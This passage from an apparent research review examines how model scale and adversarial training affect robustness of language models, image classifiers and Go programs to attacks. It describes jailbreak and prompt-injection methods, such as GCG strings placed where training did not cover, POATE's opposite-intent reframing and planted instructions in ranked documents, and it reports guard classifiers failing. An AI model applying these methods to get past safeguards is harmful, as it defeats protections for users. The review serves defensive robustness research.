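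Larger models needed fewer rounds of adversarial training, and so fewer examples, to reach a given level of robustness. They still needed more compute overall, because each example took more compute to generate and train on. A small model is therefore more efficient to make robust when a computer can generate attacks easily, but a larger model has an advantage when people have to write the attacks by hand and examples are scarce.

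The study's design complicates the result about examples, because the larger model may have learned faster partly from having harder examples. To keep total compute similar across sizes, the researchers gave the smallest model 60 training rounds and the largest only five. For both models, the attack grew from 8 search rounds to 64 over the whole run. By the fifth training round, the largest model was therefore facing attacks at the full 64 search rounds, while the smallest was still facing attacks of about 13.

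This probably isn't the whole explanation, because larger models also learned faster in the earlier experiments, without harder examples. Howe and colleagues trained Pythia models of up to about 1 billion parameters against GCG at a fixed 10 search rounds, and then tested them at 30. On IMDB, the attack success rate for the larger models dropped to 50% after three rounds of training and below 20% after ten, while the rate for the smaller models levelled off at around 50%.

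The later study gave small models enough rounds of adversarial training for a fair comparison at equal compute, and they also got below 5%. The early results had seemed to show that small models could never become as robust as large ones, though the researchers warned at the time that the small models had had too few rounds for such a comparison. Large models generally kept any advantage they started with, but adversarial training did not widen it.

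### Attacks that the model did not train on

A defender rarely knows which attack is coming, so it matters whether adversarial training protects against other attacks as well.

Training against GCG also protected models of every size against BEAST, roughly in proportion to how well they resisted GCG. This is encouraging, but BEAST was the weaker attack in this study and, like GCG, added its string at the end of the text.

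It is more realistic to train a model on a weak attack and test it on a strong one, since attackers keep inventing better methods. The evidence conflicts on whether larger models do better in this setting. Howe and colleagues first reported that training on RandomToken protected only the larger models against GCG. They suggested that these models had learned an abstract lesson, such as ignoring the last ten tokens if they look suspicious. In their later study, small models benefited more. GCG's success rate against them fell from above 95% to below 75%, while larger models gained little. GCG ran for 10 rounds in the first test and 128 in the second, which might explain the reversal, since a lesson about random tokens could be enough to stop a short search but not a long one. Across the two studies, size did not consistently help models prepare for a stronger kind of attack.

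Changing the attack's position gave a clearer result. The researchers trained models on GCG strings at the end of the text, then tested them with strings placed 90% of the way through. Large models kept most of their robustness, while smaller ones improved more slowly or stopped improving. The model size needed depended on the task. A Qwen model with 0.5 billion parameters handled the new position on Spam, but not on Harmless, which is much harder.

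Adversarial training did not reliably protect models of any size when the attacker put the string at the start of the text. The published curves for this test on Spam stop at 2.6 billion parameters and come from a single run per model, because the attack takes a lot of compute. Each change to the string means redoing the calculations for the whole text, whereas with the string at the end, the attacker could reuse those for everything before it. A much larger model might have resisted the attack. Howe and colleagues suggest that generalising to unfamiliar attacks may improve with scale, and that attacks less like those seen in training would require larger models.

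The failure is still striking because the change was so small. The attack method and the correct answer were the same, and the string was just as odd. The models seem to have mostly learned to resist strange text near the end of the input, rather than in general. This resembles the mismatched generalization that Wei and colleagues describe.

### The balance of attack and defence compute

Attackers and defenders can both get better results by using more compute, so the researchers asked how much more an attacker needs when a defender uses more. For each Pythia model on Spam, they plotted the compute used for adversarial training against the compute GCG needed per email to succeed 2% of the time. An attacker who used this much compute on each of 50 emails would get one past the filter on average.

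On a graph where both axes are logarithmic, each model's results lie roughly along a line. If D is the defence compute, A is the attack compute needed and s is the slope of the line, then

A = c × D^s

where c depends on the model. Doubling D multiplies A by 2^s. With a slope of 1, the attacker must double their compute whenever the defender does, and neither gains. For every model in the study, the slope was below 1.

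If the slope s were 0.5 (an illustrative value, not a measured one), doubling the compute for adversarial training would multiply the compute an attacker needs by 2^0.5, or about 1.4. An attacker who also doubled their compute would have more than enough. To double the compute the attacker needs, the defender would have to use four times as much. After ten doublings, the defender would be using 1,024 times as much compute, and the attacker would need only 32 times as much. The measured slopes were lower still when the attacker used a method or position that the model had not trained against.

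The slope shows how compute requirements grow, but not whether the attacker or the defender uses more compute in total. The defender trains the model once, while the attacker needs more compute for each new email. An attacker with one or two targets may use far less in total than the defender, while someone who wants to get a million emails through could use far more. An attacker who found a single string that worked on many emails would avoid most of this computation, but the study did not look for such strings.

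### Whether larger models would favour the defender

Howe and colleagues nevertheless argue that the defender could win in the long run. A line with slope below 1 shows what happens when a defender keeps training *the same model*. The lines for larger models sit higher on the graph, which means that when a defender uses the same share of pretraining compute for adversarial training, the attacker needs a larger share to break a larger model. They conclude that if this continues, attack will eventually require more compute than defence.

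An example with invented numbers shows how this can be true even though every line favours the attacker. Suppose a developer moves to a model ten times larger and keeps adversarial training at the same share of pretraining compute. All Pythia models were trained on the same amount of text, so pretraining takes ten times as much compute, and so does adversarial training. Each step of the attack also takes ten times as much, because the attacker has to run the larger model. If the number of steps stayed the same, neither side would gain. If the larger model also took 50% more steps to break, the attacker's compute would rise by a factor of 15 and the defender's by a factor of 10.

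This accounting excludes the compute used to pretrain the larger model, which far exceeds the compute used for adversarial training. A more robust spam filter would not by itself justify that pretraining. But companies already build larger models for their capabilities, so it is reasonable to ask how much adversarial training with the same proportion of compute would improve those models' robustness.

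The evidence that the trend will continue is thin. The lines for Spam go up to 6.7 billion parameters, and the largest models, which matter most for the extrapolation, have the least data. The researchers scheduled only five rounds of adversarial training for each of the models with 2.6 and 6.7 billion parameters, so each of their lines is based on about five saved copies of the model.

It is also unclear why the lines move. Howe and colleagues conclude that adversarial training "becomes more and more effective on larger models", but they also found that large models keep their initial advantage without increasing it. The higher lines might then mostly reflect that initial advantage, which was inconsistent across tasks in the undefended classifiers. Size made less difference to the Qwen models during adversarial training than to the Pythia models. If Qwen, the more modern family, is the better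 guide, the crossover could be far off or might never happen.

The argument also depends on the attacker using the kind of attack that the defender prepared for and running it on the target itself. An attacker who moves the string to the start of the text avoids much of the defender's protection. If attackers could find working strings on a small model and reuse them on a large one, the compute they need would no longer rise with the target's size. Larger models are also more attractive targets, as Howe and colleagues note, so attackers may be willing to spend more on them.

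Other limits of the study may understate the defender's prospects. GCG takes a lot of compute to produce training examples, and methods that attack a model's internal calculations directly, instead of searching for text, can find useful examples with less. Using them might raise the slope. Developers also combine adversarial training with system-level safeguards, which this study mostly left out. The researchers tried a filter that flags improbable text, since attack strings tend to look like gibberish. But BEAST made the most improbable passage even less probable in only two of 21 sampled texts. Ordinary emails and conversations already contained passages at least as improbable as the attacker's additions, so a strict filter would block many innocent texts. Howe and colleagues suggest that such a filter might help alongside other defences but is not practical alone.

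The attacker's goal is the largest difference between this study and attacks on a deployed chatbot. In the study, an attacker succeeds by changing one label, and adversarial training can show the model the correct label every time. A person trying to jailbreak a chatbot can rephrase the request, argue, invent a context or spread the attempt over a long conversation, and there may be no single correct answer to train on. The slopes come only from classifiers, so they can't be used to estimate how much compute it would take to break a leading chatbot. The study does give reason to distrust any claim of robustness based on one attack at one level of effort, because the success rate kept rising for every model in the study as the attacker used more compute.

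## Other comparisons of small and large models from one family

Howe and colleagues mostly attacked classifiers with short strings of odd tokens. Other researchers have compared small and large models using attacks in ordinary language, the kind most people try on chatbots. The results depend on the attack and on the safety training. In some families, larger models refuse plain harmful requests more often than small ones but are more vulnerable to attacks that work only if the model understands them.

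### Early results from 2022 and 2023

Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022), in *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, paid 324 crowdworkers to talk to a chatbot and get it to say harmful things. The chatbot came in three sizes, with 2.7, 13 and 52 billion parameters, and each size came in four versions:

- a plain language model, which saw one example conversation so that it would act like a chatbot
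- a prompted model, which saw 14 examples of helpful, honest and harmless conversation
- a filtered model, which wrote 16 answers and showed only the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful
- a model trained by reinforcement learning to write answers that the scoring model rated highly

The workers did not know which version they were talking to. After each conversation they rated their own success from 0 to 4, so the results are average ratings rather than attack success rates.

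The version trained by reinforcement learning became harder to attack as it grew, but size made no clear difference to the other three. The prompted model, which was given 14 good examples, was not significantly harder to attack than the plain one, although Anthropic's earlier tests with fixed questions had suggested that the examples worked well.

The scoring model was trained on the workers' attacks on the 52-billion-parameter prompted model, so the reinforcement learning was close to adversarial training. Howe and colleagues later found that larger models benefit more from such training, which agrees with this result. But the scoring model also grew with the chatbot, and a better scorer could explain the improvement. The filtered version used the same scorers and showed no trend. This is only weak evidence against that explanation, because the filtered version was already the hardest to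 attack at every size, often due to evasive answers, and so had less room to improve.

A year later, the Inverse Scaling Prize, a public contest for tasks that language models do worse as they get bigger, turned up a simple prompt injection task. *Inverse Scaling* (McKenzie, Lyzhov and colleagues, 2023) reports that it was one of 11 prize winners among 99 submissions. The prompt tells the model to ignore any instructions in the text that follows, which contains one. As training compute increased, models first got better at ignoring it and then got worse. McKenzie and colleagues suspect that larger models rely more on patterns learned in pretraining and less on the prompt.

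The contest selected for failures, so its results can't show how common they are. Most of the models had only been pretrained, and the score was the probability a model gave to the right output, not how often it obeyed the planted instruction. The trends also didn't always continue. *Inverse scaling can become U-shaped* (2022) reports that performance on six of the eleven winning tasks recovered in still larger models.

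### Jailbreaks that work better on larger models

*Can Small Language Models Reliably Resist Jailbreak Attacks?* (Wang, He and colleagues, 2026) tested 59 open chat models from 15 families, with 135 million to 5 billion parameters. The researchers put 70 harmful questions to each model, first plainly and then using 11 kinds of jailbreak. Some of the jailbreaks search through many prompts, so the success rates often reflect the best of many attempts.

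Across all 59 models, size had almost no relation to the average attack success rate. The rank correlation was +0.11, where +1 would mean that every larger model was more vulnerable than every smaller one. But the correlation was clearly positive for two attacks that rely on long, readable text. It was +0.44 for AutoDAN, which evolves variations on jailbreaks written by people, and +0.50 for SimpleAdaptive, which combines an elaborate written template with a string found by automated search.

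These correlations mix model families whose developers trained them very differently. Wang and colleagues also tested two larger models, one of which is a 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model that can be compared with the smaller Qwen3 models. The GCG attack, which Howe and colleagues also used, adds a string that looks like gibberish.

| Qwen3 model | Plain request | AutoDAN | SimpleAdaptive | GCG |
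|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion | 36% | 49% | 41% | 51% |
| 1.7 billion | 24% | 70% | 60% | 74% |
| 4 billion | 23% | 49% | 70% | 70% |
| 14 billion | 20% | 10% | 96% | 67% |

The largest model looks the safest on plain requests and AutoDAN but by far the least safe on SimpleAdaptive, so the apparent effect of size depends on which attack is used.

The StableLM 2 chat models show a similar split. The plain request worked on 76% of questions with the 1.6-billion-parameter model and on 19% with the 12-billion-parameter model, while AutoDAN's success rate rose from 66% to 86%.

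*Turning Logic Against Itself* (Sachdeva, Hazra and Gurevych, 2025) introduces a jailbreak called POATE that depends on reasoning about opposites. It turns a harmful request into a harmless one with the opposite aim, then asks for a contrast to lead the model back to the original. The attacker gets up to two attempts at each request. Sachdeva and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if both GPT-4 and a human judged the answer harmful.

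One study compared a smaller and a larger model in each of four open families: Llama 2 (7 and 70 billion parameters), Llama 3.1 (8 and 70 billion), Gemma 2 (9 and 27 billion) and Phi-3 (mini and medium). It also compared GPT-3.5 Turbo with GPT-4o as the larger model, though this comparison is looser because they come from different generations. The larger models were more vulnerable on all three sets of requests, by about 12, 8 and 10 percentage points on average. Each set had 50 requests, so a rise of 10 points means only five more successful attacks per model, a small effect for any one model. With only two sizes per family, it isn't clear whether the rise continues.

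*How Well Can Reasoning Models Identify and Recover from Unhelpful Thoughts?* (2025) reports a similar result for a different kind of attack, in which researchers inserted a jailbreak into the model's own reasoning as if the model had written it. The smallest model in each family resisted best. This attack requires unusual access, since users of a hosted chatbot normally can't edit its reasoning.

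### Prompt injections give a less regular picture

In *The Vulnerability of LLM Rankers to Prompt Injection Attacks*, Yin, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied models that rank search results. The attacker adds text to a document that the model had not judged the most relevant, to get the model to choose it. Some of the added texts are instructions to pick the document, while others redefine relevance to favour it.

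The table shows how often each kind of text changed the model's choice between two documents. Yin and colleagues made one attempt at each of 4,096 comparisons, with the text placed at the end of the document.

| Model | Order to pick the document | New definition of relevance |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 1 billion | 15.6% | 3.9% |
| Gemma 3, 4 billion | 61.2% | 38.2% |
| Gemma 3, 12 billion | 95.5% | 91.6% |
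| Gemma 3, 27 billion | 99.1% | 71.0% |
| Qwen3, 0.6 billion | 99.9% | 75.3% |
| Qwen3, 1.7 billion | 99.6% | 3.3% |
| Qwen3, 8 billion | 95.7% | 8.0% |
| Qwen3, 14 billion | 90.0% | 98.2% |
| Qwen3, 32 billion | 95.9% | 95.4% |

Vulnerability mostly rose with size in Gemma 3. In Qwen3, even the smallest model nearly always obeyed the direct order, and the new definition's success rate fell from 75% to 3% and then rose to 98% across model sizes. When the models chose from four documents instead of two, the new definition worked more often on larger models in both families, with only small dips.

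Part of the rise in Gemma 3 occurs because the smallest model could hardly do the task even without an attack. Yin and colleagues also had the models rerank the results of a keyword search and scored the ranking from 0 to 1. The keyword search alone scored 0.51, and reranking by Gemma 3 1B lowered the score to 0.23. The attacks left that score almost unchanged because it was already low. The 12-billion-parameter model scored 0.72 without an attack, but the attacks lowered its score by 0.56 on average, to about 0.16, which is worse than the 1B model scored under attack.

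In *Readable Before Actionable*, Yu, Xing and colleagues (2026) planted instructions in data that a model was supposed to process and made one attempt with each of 480 prompts. The attack success rate for the Qwen2.5 models rose from 32.1% at 0.5 billion parameters to 37.5% at 1.5 billion, was 37.1% at 3 billion, then rose to 47.0% at 7 billion and fell to 42.5% at 14 billion.

The fall at the end may not be real. The gap of 4.5 points is only about 1.4 standard errors even if all 480 prompts are treated as independent, and they aren't fully independent because they reused the same 40 planted instructions. Yu and colleagues also rounded the largest model's parameters to 4 bits to fit it on their hardware, so it differed from the others in more than size. The rise from 32% to 47% is much harder to attribute to chance.

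Evidence on commercial models is sparse. *INFUSE* (2026) is a benchmark of injection attacks on agents, with a language model judging whether each attack succeeded. Attacks succeeded in 26.3% of runs with GPT-5, 12.6% with the newer GPT-5.4, and 8.4% with the smaller GPT-5-Nano. The comparison is rough because GPT-5 and GPT-5.4 did not face all the attacks that GPT-5-Nano did. The 3.2% success rate against Claude Sonnet 4.6 is misleadingly low because a spending limit cut those runs short.

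*RIPA* (2026) reports a similar reversal in models that control robots, where the attack hides instructions in what the robot senses. Llama 3.3 70B obeyed every variant of the attack in each of 100 runs. The much smaller Llama 3 8B resisted a plainly worded override every time, though it always obeyed instructions disguised as part of the prompt's structure. The models come from different releases, and *RIPA* warns against reading a trend into them. The result does show that having many more parameters is not enough to protect a model.

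### Can better comprehension make a model more vulnerable?

Wang et al. and Sachdeva et al. explain the rises in attack success similarly. A fluent attack works through its meaning, so it fails if the model can't follow the story, contrast or chain of instructions. Larger models follow instructions better, so more of these attacks work on them. Safety training might then bring the success rate down again once a model understands an attack well enough to recognise it. If so, each attack would have its own rise and fall in success rate, with the rise starting when models begin to understand it.

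Some small models seem to resist complex attacks because they can't follow them, and the best evidence comes from models that usually answer harmful questions asked directly. MobiLlama, a family of small models, answered the plain harmful question 53% of the time at 0.5 billion parameters and 64% at 1 billion. Crescendo, an attack that approaches the harmful request gradually over a conversation, succeeded only 1% and 9% of the time on the same models. Safety training is unlikely to explain that difference, since the models usually answered the direct question. Wang and colleagues had another model score how relevant the answers were to the attacker's goal, and the families that seemed to resist complex attacks gave the least relevant answers.

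Small models also did well against jailbreaks in rarer languages, apparently because they couldn't understand those languages. This matches what Wei and colleagues found with Base64 and GPT-3.5 Turbo.

Some of the attacks that Sachdeva and colleagues used for comparison also succeeded more often against more capable models. One exploits a model's ability to follow plausible but false reasoning. It never succeeded against Llama 2 7B, Llama 3.1 8B or Phi-3 mini, but succeeded on 56% to 90% of requests with GPT-4o, depending on the request set. Newer models can also be more vulnerable than older ones of similar size. POATE succeeded on 26% to 46% of requests with Llama 2 7B and 54% to 76% with the more capable Llama 3.1 8B, though GCG did no better against the newer model. Meta also changed the safety training between those generations, so this comparison is only suggestive.

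Better comprehension cannot be the only reason attacks succeed more often on larger models. An attack that uses gibberish, such as GCG, should gain little from the target's better comprehension. But in the SmolLM2 family, which Wang and colleagues use to illustrate the effect, GCG's success rate rose from 31% at 135 million parameters to 73% at 1.7 billion. The plain request worked about equally often at both sizes, so the larger model was not simply more willing or more able to answer. AutoDAN's success rate rose even more, from 0% to 61%, which is consistent with comprehension playing some part.

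Comprehension doesn't explain why a new definition of relevance misled a Qwen3 ranker with 0.6 billion parameters far more often than one with 1.7 billion, either. A model can also be useful without becoming vulnerable. Flan-T5 XL, an older model with 3 billion parameters and a different architecture, ranked search results about as well as Llama 3.1 8B, but the planted texts changed its choices only about 3% of the time. Yin and colleagues credit the architecture, which reads the whole input at once instead of from left to right. But Flan-T5 may be bad at following unfamiliar instructions, since it couldn't produce a ranked list in the required format even without an attack. Its resistance would then be consistent with the comprehension explanation, but nobody has separated the effect of the architecture from that of poor instruction-following.

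Yu and colleagues suggest that training and the format of the conversation explain the differences between models, without appealing to comprehension. They suggest this partly because Llama 3.1 8B had a success rate of 27%, compared with 47% for a Qwen model of nearly the same size. They also trained simple classifiers on the models' internal states. In all six models, including the smallest, the classifiers could distinguish text that was there as an instruction from text that was there as data, using only an early layer. The models still obeyed many of the planted instructions, so a model can represent this distinction internally without acting on it.

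There is less evidence for the later fall than for the rise. The explanation predicts both the drop in AutoDAN's success rate from 70% to 10% in Qwen3 and the improvement that Ganguli and colleagues saw with reinforcement learning. POATE also became much weaker when Sachdeva and colleagues told models to work out the intent of a request before answering. With GPT-4o, its success rate fell from between 58% and 86% to zero. A model that can follow the attack can apparently also recognize it, at least when told to check for intent. However, the attack wasn't adapted to the new instructions, and its success rate doesn't show whether the model also refused harmless requests.

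Some other attacks have not yet become less successful as models grow. SimpleAdaptive's success rate was still rising at 14 billion parameters, and POATE's at 70 billion. The ranking attacks succeeded almost every time against Llama 3.3 70B and GPT-4.1 mini. Training a model to refuse harmful requests wouldn't help against these attacks, because choosing one document over another is not harmful in itself. Larger models also don't always recognise harmful prompts better. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) tested models that developers use to screen prompts, and found that Llama Guard 3 was right 60% of the time with 1 billion parameters and 48% with 8 billion.

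Researchers could test the comprehension explanation more directly by giving several sizes of one model family the same safety training, then sorting the failed attacks into refusals and misunderstandings. The explanation remains plausible if small models mostly misunderstand the attacks, but it is wrong if they mostly refuse. It would also be doubtful if every model in the family could correctly restate the request in an attack and the attack still succeeded more often on the larger ones. The relevance scores from Wang and colleagues are a step towards this test, but they compare whole families rather than sizes within one.

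Using the same safety training matters because models in the same family often differ in more than size. The seven chat versions of TinyLlama all have 1.1 billion parameters, but their average attack success rates in Wang and colleagues' tests range from 26% to 59%. MiniCPM 2B's rate rose from 42% to 61% when its developers added a further stage of training on human preferences. These differences are as large as most size effects in this literature, so a trend across three or four models could easily come from training choices.

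Most of these models are also small and open, and many can only just understand a complicated prompt. Comprehension should matter most for models at that level. The leading commercial models easily understand every attack described here, so making them more capable would not expose them to these attacks in the same way. It could still expose them to attacks that today's models cannot follow.

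## Adversarial training in image classifiers, Go programs and large language models

Howe and colleagues gave their largest language models only five rounds of adversarial training. Other researchers have taken the method much further with image classifiers, where it has been used longest, and with Go programs that play better than any human. In both fields it works well against attacks like the ones used in training, but it has not yet produced a system that holds up against a new attack designed to beat it.

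### Image classifiers

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes, such as horses, ships and trucks. In the usual test, an attacker who knows everything about the classifier may change each pixel's value by up to 8/255 of its full range, a change that is hard to see. Robust accuracy is the share of images that the classifier still labels correctly. Researchers normally measure it with AutoAttack, which combines four attacks and counts an image as misclassified if any of them succeeds. The best published robust accuracy rose from 44% to 71% over about six years. Without an attack, the best classifiers label almost every image correctly.

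Debenedetti, Wan and colleagues (2023), in *Scaling Compute Is Not All You Need for Adversarial Robustness*, asked how much further compute could take this. They adversarially trained 320 classifiers, varying the size of the network, the length of training and the strength of the training attack. The best robust accuracy at each level of compute roughly followed the formula

robust accuracy = C × compute^0.01

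where C is a constant. With an exponent this small, ten times the compute multiplies accuracy by only 10^0.01, or about 1.023. A classifier at 60% would rise to about 61.4%. Getting from 60% to 70% would take about five million times the compute, while the electricity bill would grow almost in proportion.

That projection is too pessimistic as a forecast for the whole field. The fit covers only about a hundredfold range of compute, and the best classifier in the study reached 60.1% when others had already reported 71%. Debenedetti and colleagues also tried to reproduce a training recipe whose inventors had reported 63.6%, but got 59.9%. Their formula estimates how robustness grows with compute under particular training methods, and a better method can exceed those estimates. For example, robustness grew faster with compute when they added a million synthetic images to the training data.

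Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues (2024), in *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies*, used much more synthetic data than earlier work and trained their best classifier on 500 million samples. It reached 73.7%, a record at the time. They also trained a network with 79 million parameters using as much compute as the previous record holder, which had 267 million. The smaller network scored about one percentage point higher. Earlier classifiers had used too much of their compute on model size and too little on data.

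To estimate how far this could go, Bartoldson and colleagues fitted a formula for the loss L, a measure of error on ordinary and attacked images:

L = A/N^α + B/D^β + E

Here N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images and the other letters are constants. A larger network shrinks the term with A, and more images shrink the term with B, but E stays the same. The formula implies that robust accuracy would reach only about 90%, even with unlimited compute and perfect synthetic images. Matching human performance, also estimated at about 90%, would take roughly 10^30 calculations, or about 3,000 years of work for 25,000 high-end chips.

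The human figure comes from a small test in which three members of the research team labelled the 2,629 attacked images, out of 10,000, that their best classifier had got wrong. On average they labelled about 64% of these correctly. Their overall accuracy would be 90.5% if they also got the other 7,371 right.

Many of the three people's mistakes were reasonable, because the attack had sometimes changed what the picture showed. An image labelled "horse" might no longer look like a horse. The researchers used the people's answers and GPT-4's to class 727 such images as invalid. Without those images, the classifier's robust accuracy was 79.5% and estimated human accuracy was 96.5%. The invalid images therefore explain part of the classifier's shortfall, but a gap of 17 points remains.

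The projected ceiling and the human score are both about 90%, which is weak evidence for a hard limit. The projection extends to about a billion times the compute of the best classifier, and the human score is based on three people. The attack also targeted the classifier, so the test doesn't measure how well people would do against images designed to fool people.

Adversarial training protected these classifiers against attacks found by other search methods. Robust accuracy under AutoAttack is usually only about one point lower than under a simpler attack that resembles the training attack. But both studies used the same limit on pixel changes in training and testing. *Get RICH or Die Scaling* (2025) suggests that distance from the training data matters. Researchers gave models that answer questions about images more computation at answer time. For a model with light adversarial training,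 the extra computation helped little against strong attacks until the researchers reduced the limit on pixel changes to 16/255.

Making classifiers robust also made them less accurate on ordinary images. Bartoldson and colleagues' record-setting classifier labelled 93.7% of unaltered images correctly, compared with almost 100% for the best ordinary classifiers.

### A superhuman Go program with a blind spot

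If classifiers fail under attack because they aren't good enough at their task, a much more capable system should be safe. KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program, is a good test of this because it plays far better than any human. It learned mostly by playing against itself. Before each move, it uses a neural network to search possible continuations, and it plays better when it examines more positions.

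Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022), in *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, trained an attacking program against a frozen copy of KataGo. The attacker could run KataGo's network on any position but couldn't see its parameters. It first learned to get KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the attacker was ahead on points. This tactic won 99.9% of games when KataGo did no search. After the researchers restricted when KataGo could pass, the attacker lost all of the next 1,000 games.

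They trained a new attacker against the patched program, and it found a more serious weakness. The attacker gets KataGo to build a ring of connected stones around some of the attacker's stones, then captures the whole ring. KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning typically stays above 99% for most of the game and often collapses one move before the capture. This "cyclic" attack won 97% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, which makes it much stronger than human players. At 10 million positions per move, the attack still won 72% of 50 games. Training the attacker took about 14% of the compute used to train KataGo.

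The attacker loses to amateurs at Go and beats KataGo only by exploiting something that KataGo misjudges. One of the researchers, a Go expert, learned the attack from the game records and used it without a computer's help. He won more than 90% of his games against a top-ranked KataGo bot on a public server, and even won after giving the bot a nine-stone head start. Other people have since used cyclic attacks against several leading Go programs.

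KataGo's developers responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its practice games, at first 0.08%, from positions with a cyclic attack under way. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 50 games against a version that examined only 32 positions per move. But after more training against the defended program, the attacker won 47% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move.

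Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested this defence for longer and tried two others. In the first, they ran nine rounds of training KataGo against the latest attacker and then training the attacker against the new KataGo. In the second, they replaced KataGo's type of network, which analyses the board by combining small local patterns, with a transformer, the type that language models use. The table combines their results with those of Wang and colleagues.

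| Defence | Attack | Positions examined per move | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (2022) | Cyclic | 4,096 | 97% |
| None (2022) | Cyclic | 10 million | 72% |
| Practice positions (May 2023) | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 47% |
| Practice positions (December 2023) | Cyclic, retrained | 4,096 | 65% |
| Practice positions (December 2023) | "Gift" | 512 | 91% |
| Practice positions (May 2024) | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 56% |
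| Nine rounds | Attacker from the last round | 65,536 | 42% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, newly trained | 512 | 81% |
| Nine rounds | Cyclic, newly trained | 4,096 | 4% |
| Transformer | Cyclic, retrained | 65,536 | 78% |

In the "gift" attack, which doesn't use a ring, KataGo needlessly gives up two stones, and a rule against repeating positions then stops it from recapturing. Practice against ring attacks did not remove this quite different weakness. Training the attacker took only 6% as much compute as training KataGo.

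Adversarial training did not fully remove the cyclic weakness either. After nine rounds, KataGo lost only a few percent of its games against attackers it had already trained on. The new attacks that beat it mostly used rings with a different shape or different stones inside. People find these differences subtle and the new attacks no harder to defend against, but KataGo apparently did not learn the general idea that connects them.

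The defences still increased the compute needed for an attack. The newly trained attacker in the table used less than 5% of the defended program's training compute and won 81% of games when KataGo examined 512 positions per move, but its win rate stopped improving at 4% when KataGo examined 4,096. The attacker from the last round, which did better against deep search, needed 26% of the defended program's training compute. Wang and colleagues had earlier suggested that enough adversarial training might make exploiting KataGo impractical because of the compute required. Tseng and colleagues also found that protecting KataGo from a *fixed* attack took little compute. Finding new attacks to train on was the bottleneck, and took 18 times as much compute as training against them.

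The defences differed in how much they reduced ordinary playing strength. KataGo's developers kept the share of practice positions small to preserve its normal play. Tseng and colleagues used 18% of the training games in their nine rounds for defence and accepted that KataGo might become weaker in ordinary games. The transformer played worse than KataGo's usual network with the same amount of search.

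### How far the Go results apply to text

The transformer's failure makes it unlikely that KataGo's type of network caused the weakness. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likelier cause. A program that plays only against copies of itself gets little practice in positions that rarely arise in those games, so it can become superhuman without learning to judge them. Measures of average strength would not reveal this gap, since ordinary opponents rarely create such positions either. Similarly, a language model could do very well on general tests but fail on a kind of hostile prompt it has never seen.

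In several ways Go should be easier to defend than text. An attacker can only place a stone or pass, the winner is always clear, and resisting an attack doesn't conflict with playing well. Tseng and colleagues infer that robustness will be even harder to achieve in more open-ended settings.

But KataGo has to learn from examples, whereas a language model can read an explanation of an attack and how to avoid it, as a human novice could with the cyclic attack. It may also already know about many tricks from its pretraining text. The attackers in these studies had unlimited practice against a program that never changed. A company can update a chatbot or block an account that keeps probing it, though this doesn't help if attackers can practise on a copy.

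The kind of failure also differs. The attacker makes KataGo fail at its own goal of winning, while a jailbroken chatbot may do exactly what the user asks. The Go results are therefore weak evidence about whether a capable model will refuse harmful requests. They do show that a highly skilled system can be tricked into acting against its own goal, but not how often such tricks would work in text.

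### Training on changes inside a language model

Finding attacks to train on takes a lot of compute for language models too. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) explains one reason. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter and calculate the effect, but can't change a word slightly, so searches such as GCG have to try many whole-token swaps.

A language model, however, converts each token into a list of numbers called an embedding, and its layers then compute further numbers called activations. Researchers can slightly change the embeddings or activations in whatever direction most harms the model's behavior, and train the model to behave well anyway. This takes much less computation than searching for adversarial text.

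*Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models* (Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin, 2026) describes earlier work in which training chat models on changed embeddings often made them more robust to several families of attack, including attacks made of real text. The models also became less useful. A later method added paraphrased attacks to the training and improved robustness further, but often with a similar loss of usefulness.

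One possible reason for the loss is that a small change to an embedding may not match any text a user could type, so the model may lose some ability by learning to resist attacks that can't occur. Training on changed embeddings may also fail to protect against some realistic attacks. Adding a whole sentence to a document is very different from slightly changing the words already there, and Tamber and colleagues found in their experiments that the training did not reliably protect against added sentences.

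### Short attacks in training and long attacks in use

Another way to save compute is to train on short attacks and hope that the protection extends to longer ones. *Short-length Adversarial Training Helps LLMs Defend Long-length Jailbreak Attacks* (Fu, Ding and colleagues, 2025) studies jailbreaks that add a string of tokens to the end of a harmful request. Longer strings make stronger attacks but take more memory and time to generate.

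They proved a bound on the error of the same kind of simplified model that Zhang and colleagues analysed in *Bigger Is Safer*, when an attacker changes the last few examples in its prompt. The bound depends on the ratio

sqrt(M_test) / M_train

where M_test is the number of changed examples in the attack and M_train is the number used in adversarial training. Keeping this ratio constant means that when an attacker makes a string four times as long, the defender needs to make the training strings only twice as long. The relationship describes how lengths grow together. It does not mean that training on strings of 10 tokens will stop every string of 100.

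Fu and colleagues then trained five open language models on strings found with GCG. Attack success rates, which reflect the best string a search found, rose with the ratio in the formula, as the theory predicts. Training on 20-token strings reduced the success rate of strings up to 120 tokens long by at least 30% in every experiment.

This is useful protection against longer attacks of the same kind, but the attacks were still optimised strings at the end of a request. The proof also assumes that the attacker can change each example only by a limited amount. Earlier theoretical work without this limit found that an attacker could always succeed by changing a single example. The limit is a reasonable way to model a fixed vocabulary of tokens. It is less clear what the limit would mean for a role-play or a forged calendar note, where a few ordinary words can change the meaning of everything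 else.

To limit the loss of usefulness, Fu and colleagues trained the models on ordinary instructions at the same time. An adjustable weight set how much the training favored refusing attacks over answering normal requests well.

### Training against one kind of attack and facing another

Tamber and colleagues tested directly whether protection against one kind of attack carries over to others. They studied models that score text, including rerankers, which sort search results by relevance, and reward models, which rate a chatbot's answers during its training. As with Howe and colleagues' classifiers, measuring an attack's success requires no judge.

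The table shows results for rerankers with 0.6 billion parameters. The added-sentence attack inserts a random, unrelated sentence into a relevant passage and succeeds if the passage's score goes up at all. Each inserted sentence counts as one attempt. The word-swap attack uses the model's gradients to replace tokens in an irrelevant passage until it ranks first, and its reported result is the best from a search of up to 512 steps. Because this search is thorough, the average number of edits is more informative than the success rate. An attack that never succeeds counts as 512 edits.

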